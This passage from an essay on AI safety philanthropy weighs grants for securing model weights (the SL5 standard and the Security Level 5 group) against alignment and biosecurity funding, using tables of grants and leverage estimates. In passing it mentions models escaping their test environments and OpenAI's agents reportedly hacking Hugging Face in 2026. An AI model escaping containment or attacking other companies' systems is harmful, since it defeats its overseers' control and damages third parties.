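| SecureBio | Biosecurity | $31,000 | $896,000 |
| SecureDNA Foundation | Screening DNA orders | $30,000 | $662,000 |

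The first two grants total about $1 million, or 1.6 percent of the round, and the two biosecurity grants total about $1.6 million, or 2.5 percent. A few other recipients work on secure hardware, so the share for weight security is probably somewhat higher than 1.6 percent. Even so, cutting that funding would free little money for biosecurity or alignment.

The fund's sister company is offering a larger sum, $5 million to $20 million, as a prize for whoever starts a system in which AI labs inspect each other under independent supervision. The inspections would cover security risks that arise before a model's release, such as leaks from the lab or a model escaping its test environment. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, plus one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million.

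Training security specialists is cheaper. The Heron AI Security Fellowship, for example, is a four-month remote programme in which experienced cybersecurity professionals do research on securing advanced AI. Programmes like this can ease the shortage of specialists without drawing people away from alignment research.

### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft SL5 standard, began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It helps AI labs prepare for SL5 but doesn't try to persuade them to adopt it now.

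The group grew from about 40 people in May 2025 to more than 100 by the end of the year. Security engineers from the labs worked on the technical questions with government specialists and data-centre companies, and senior figures from the same sectors advised on strategy. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, and Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA.

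The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) credits Coefficient Giving with supporting the task force but doesn't give an amount. The institute's other donors that year included Longview, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon's cloud business. Their gifts may have gone to its other projects, such as protecting schools from ransomware.

The task force has since become a separate organisation called Security Level 5. It is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with the labs, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The $439,000 from Tallinn and Moskovitz would pay one engineer $300,000 a year for less than 18 months, so the organisation needs other funding for this work.

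It also uses the labs' time. If 100 participants each gave one week, that would be about two years of work by people the labs find very hard to replace. Thiergart advised outside groups to work on what the labs' security leaders say they need, because the labs' own teams will have to install most of it.

### How much lab spending can a grant move?

A small grant for a standard can have a large effect if labs then spend their own money to meet it. Suppose a $5 million grant has a 10 percent chance of causing labs to spend $200 million on security. The expected increase in security spending is $20 million, or $4 per grant dollar.

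That estimate is too high, because the labs might have spent some of the $200 million anyway. If pressure from customers and governments would have led them to spend $120 million, the grant could cause only the other $80 million. The average then falls to $8 million, or $1.60 per dollar granted.

Some of the extra spending may also come from the labs' budgets for other safety work. If the funder would otherwise have given the $5 million to alignment, alignment loses that money too.

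| Displacement rate at the labs | Labs' other safety spending falls by | Total loss, including the $5 million grant | Good each security dollar must do to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $5 million | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | $2.4 million | $7.4 million | 0.93 |
| 1 | $8 million | $13 million | 1.63 |

The last column is the total loss divided by the $8 million of extra security. A figure of 0.63 means the grant is worthwhile if a dollar of security does at least 63 percent as much good as a dollar of other safety work. This calculation ignores any value the standard has apart from the spending it causes.

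Leverage shouldn't reassure someone who thinks weight security is nearly useless, because at a displacement rate of 1, the $5 million grant removes $13 million from other safety work. A rich lab in a year of rapid growth is probably nearer the top of the table, but this may not hold in a bad year.

This calculation can also undervalue a standard. If the grant leads labs to spend the whole $200 million in 2028 instead of 2030, total spending doesn't change, but the weights are safer for those two years, which is most of the point of preparing early.

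It can also be unfair to the alternatives. A grant for alignment might persuade labs to spend more too, and a grant for DNA screening might help win a new law. RAND expects an EU screening law to bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, so a grant with a 1 percent chance of bringing the law forward by a year would be worth about €46 million. That figure is a benefit, whereas the $8 million is only spending. Nobody has measured the probability in either case, and the 10 percent above is only an assumption.

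Funders can also count the same success several times. If Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and Moskovitz each claimed credit for the full $20 million for helping the same organisation, their claims would total $60 million.

### Would somebody else have paid?

If a charity gives a lab a useful monitoring tool, the lab has less need to buy safety work itself, and the total amount of safety may end up about the same. So a funder has to ask how much the total will change after everyone has adjusted, as well as whether the grantee produced something useful.

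This argument is strongest for work that resembles what labs already do. It therefore counts against grants that help labs reach SL2 or SL3, which they have commercial reasons to reach on their own. It counts much less against preparing for SL5, for which those reasons are weak. A standard would also replace little of a lab's own spending, because a lab that adopts it still has to buy the building and the chips. At most, the lab saves the money it would have spent designing its own standard.

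Governments could also have paid for the preparation, as Nevo proposes. If a charity does some of the work first, officials might use that as an excuse to do nothing. They might equally find it easier to act, since they would have a draft to start from.

Another version of the argument is that companies and governments often take a risk seriously only after a visible accident, as they probably did after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. If charitable funding prevents small accidents, the public may stay complacent and stronger rules may be delayed. On this view, funders should prefer political advocacy, or ambitious alignment research that no lab would pay for.

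The possibility that a theft would persuade people is a poor reason to neglect weight security. If a state steals the weights, the theft may stay secret and warn nobody. The lab also can't undo a theft, so waiting for one would be risky even if it did persuade people.

Economists have measured a related effect, in which government grants to charities crowd out private donations. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, studied more than 8,000 American charities that received such grants. They found that private donations fell by about 75 cents for each dollar of grant, mostly because the charities put less effort into fundraising.

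The same might happen to a safety group that receives a large grant and stops applying elsewhere. But the donors it no longer asks may give to another safety group instead, so the loss to the whole field would be smaller than 75 percent. The study also concerns government grants and private donors, and there seems to be no similar estimate of how much AI labs cut their own spending when a charity helps them.

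The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records contain a possible case of one donor replacing another. In 2025 Tallinn gave SecureBio and SecureDNA about $2.25 million. In 2026 Moskovitz gave them about $1.56 million through the same fund, and Tallinn gave only $61,000. The two groups received less in total than in 2025. The drop in Tallinn's giving could have other causes, such as a change in the groups' needs or in how the assessors divided grants between the two donors.

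Overlap between funders can also protect a field when one of them cuts its support. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters of one AI safety research group. Suppose one of them moved $5 million from this group to weight security, and the others replaced $3 million of it with money they would not otherwise have given to safety. The displacement rate would be 1 for the first funder but only 0.4 for the field.

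### Money or people?

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, says its main constraint is now staff time rather than money, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. It has sped up its decisions to keep pace. For example, it approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation.

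When staff time is the limit, a weight security grant may take up a month of a grantmaker's time without taking money from alignment. The bulletin estimates that Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety, or over $14 million of grants per person in 2026. Investigating a $500,000 grant to a small security group could keep the funder from making a larger grant elsewhere. This may put small fields at a disadvantage even when nobody doubts their value.

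Money is still short elsewhere. Manifund, a platform that lets chosen experts make small grants quickly, was asking donors to fund its 2026 programme. Its *Regranting in 2026* illustrates what early money can do with the example of Timaeus, an alignment research group that four Manifund grantmakers gave $143,000 to start in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant to date. A few hundred thousand dollars can still decide whether a new group exists, and Security Level 5 is at about that scale.

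### New donors from AI companies

Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 could greatly increase philanthropic funding. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, a stake worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many of its 5,300 employees may also give, and the company matches their gifts of shares. If the founders gave 5 percent of their pledge to AI safety over ten years, that would come to $560 million a year, more than half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026.

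Little of this money has arrived yet. Pollard notes that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The new donors may prefer global health or animal welfare, and the value of their gifts depends on the company's share price. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have given away their fortunes.

Coefficient Giving is already spending faster, partly because it expects other donors to follow and because organisations need time to hire before they can use larger sums. A foundation that expects more money later has less reason to save, so it can fund a weight security project today without turning down an alignment project.

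Older foundations are also providing money. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) has announced a $100 million initiative on emerging technology and security, which builds on $10 million of trial grants. This is new money for AI safety and security, though it may have come at the expense of the foundation's other causes.

More money won't quickly produce more people who understand both AI and state hacking. If the new donors all try to fund such people at once, salaries will rise, and some security engineers may leave labs for non-profits. The tradeoff would then be over the labs' staff rather than the funders' budgets.

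### What funders prefer

No major funder appears to have argued publicly that charities should cut weight security to pay for biosecurity, or the reverse, but funders' priorities differ. Tallinn's stated priorities include certifying data centres, building controls into AI hardware and ensuring that people can switch AI systems off. Weight security complements these measures, because they are of little use if someone can copy a model and run it elsewhere.

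Coefficient Giving supports security, but its largest commitments have gone to alignment and related research, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Its biosecurity programme, as described in *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, funds both preventing engineered threats and responding if prevention fails. Response work would be useful whether or not anyone steals a model. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme focuses more on societal defence.

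Funders may think weight security is important even though they spend little on it. Writing a standard takes a small team and part-time help from outside experts, whereas an alignment group needs computing power and salaries high enough to compete with the labs. If Security Level 5's mock data centres lead to full-scale trials, its costs will rise sharply, and funders will have to choose between weight security and other safety work, which they have so far avoided because the grant was only $439,000.
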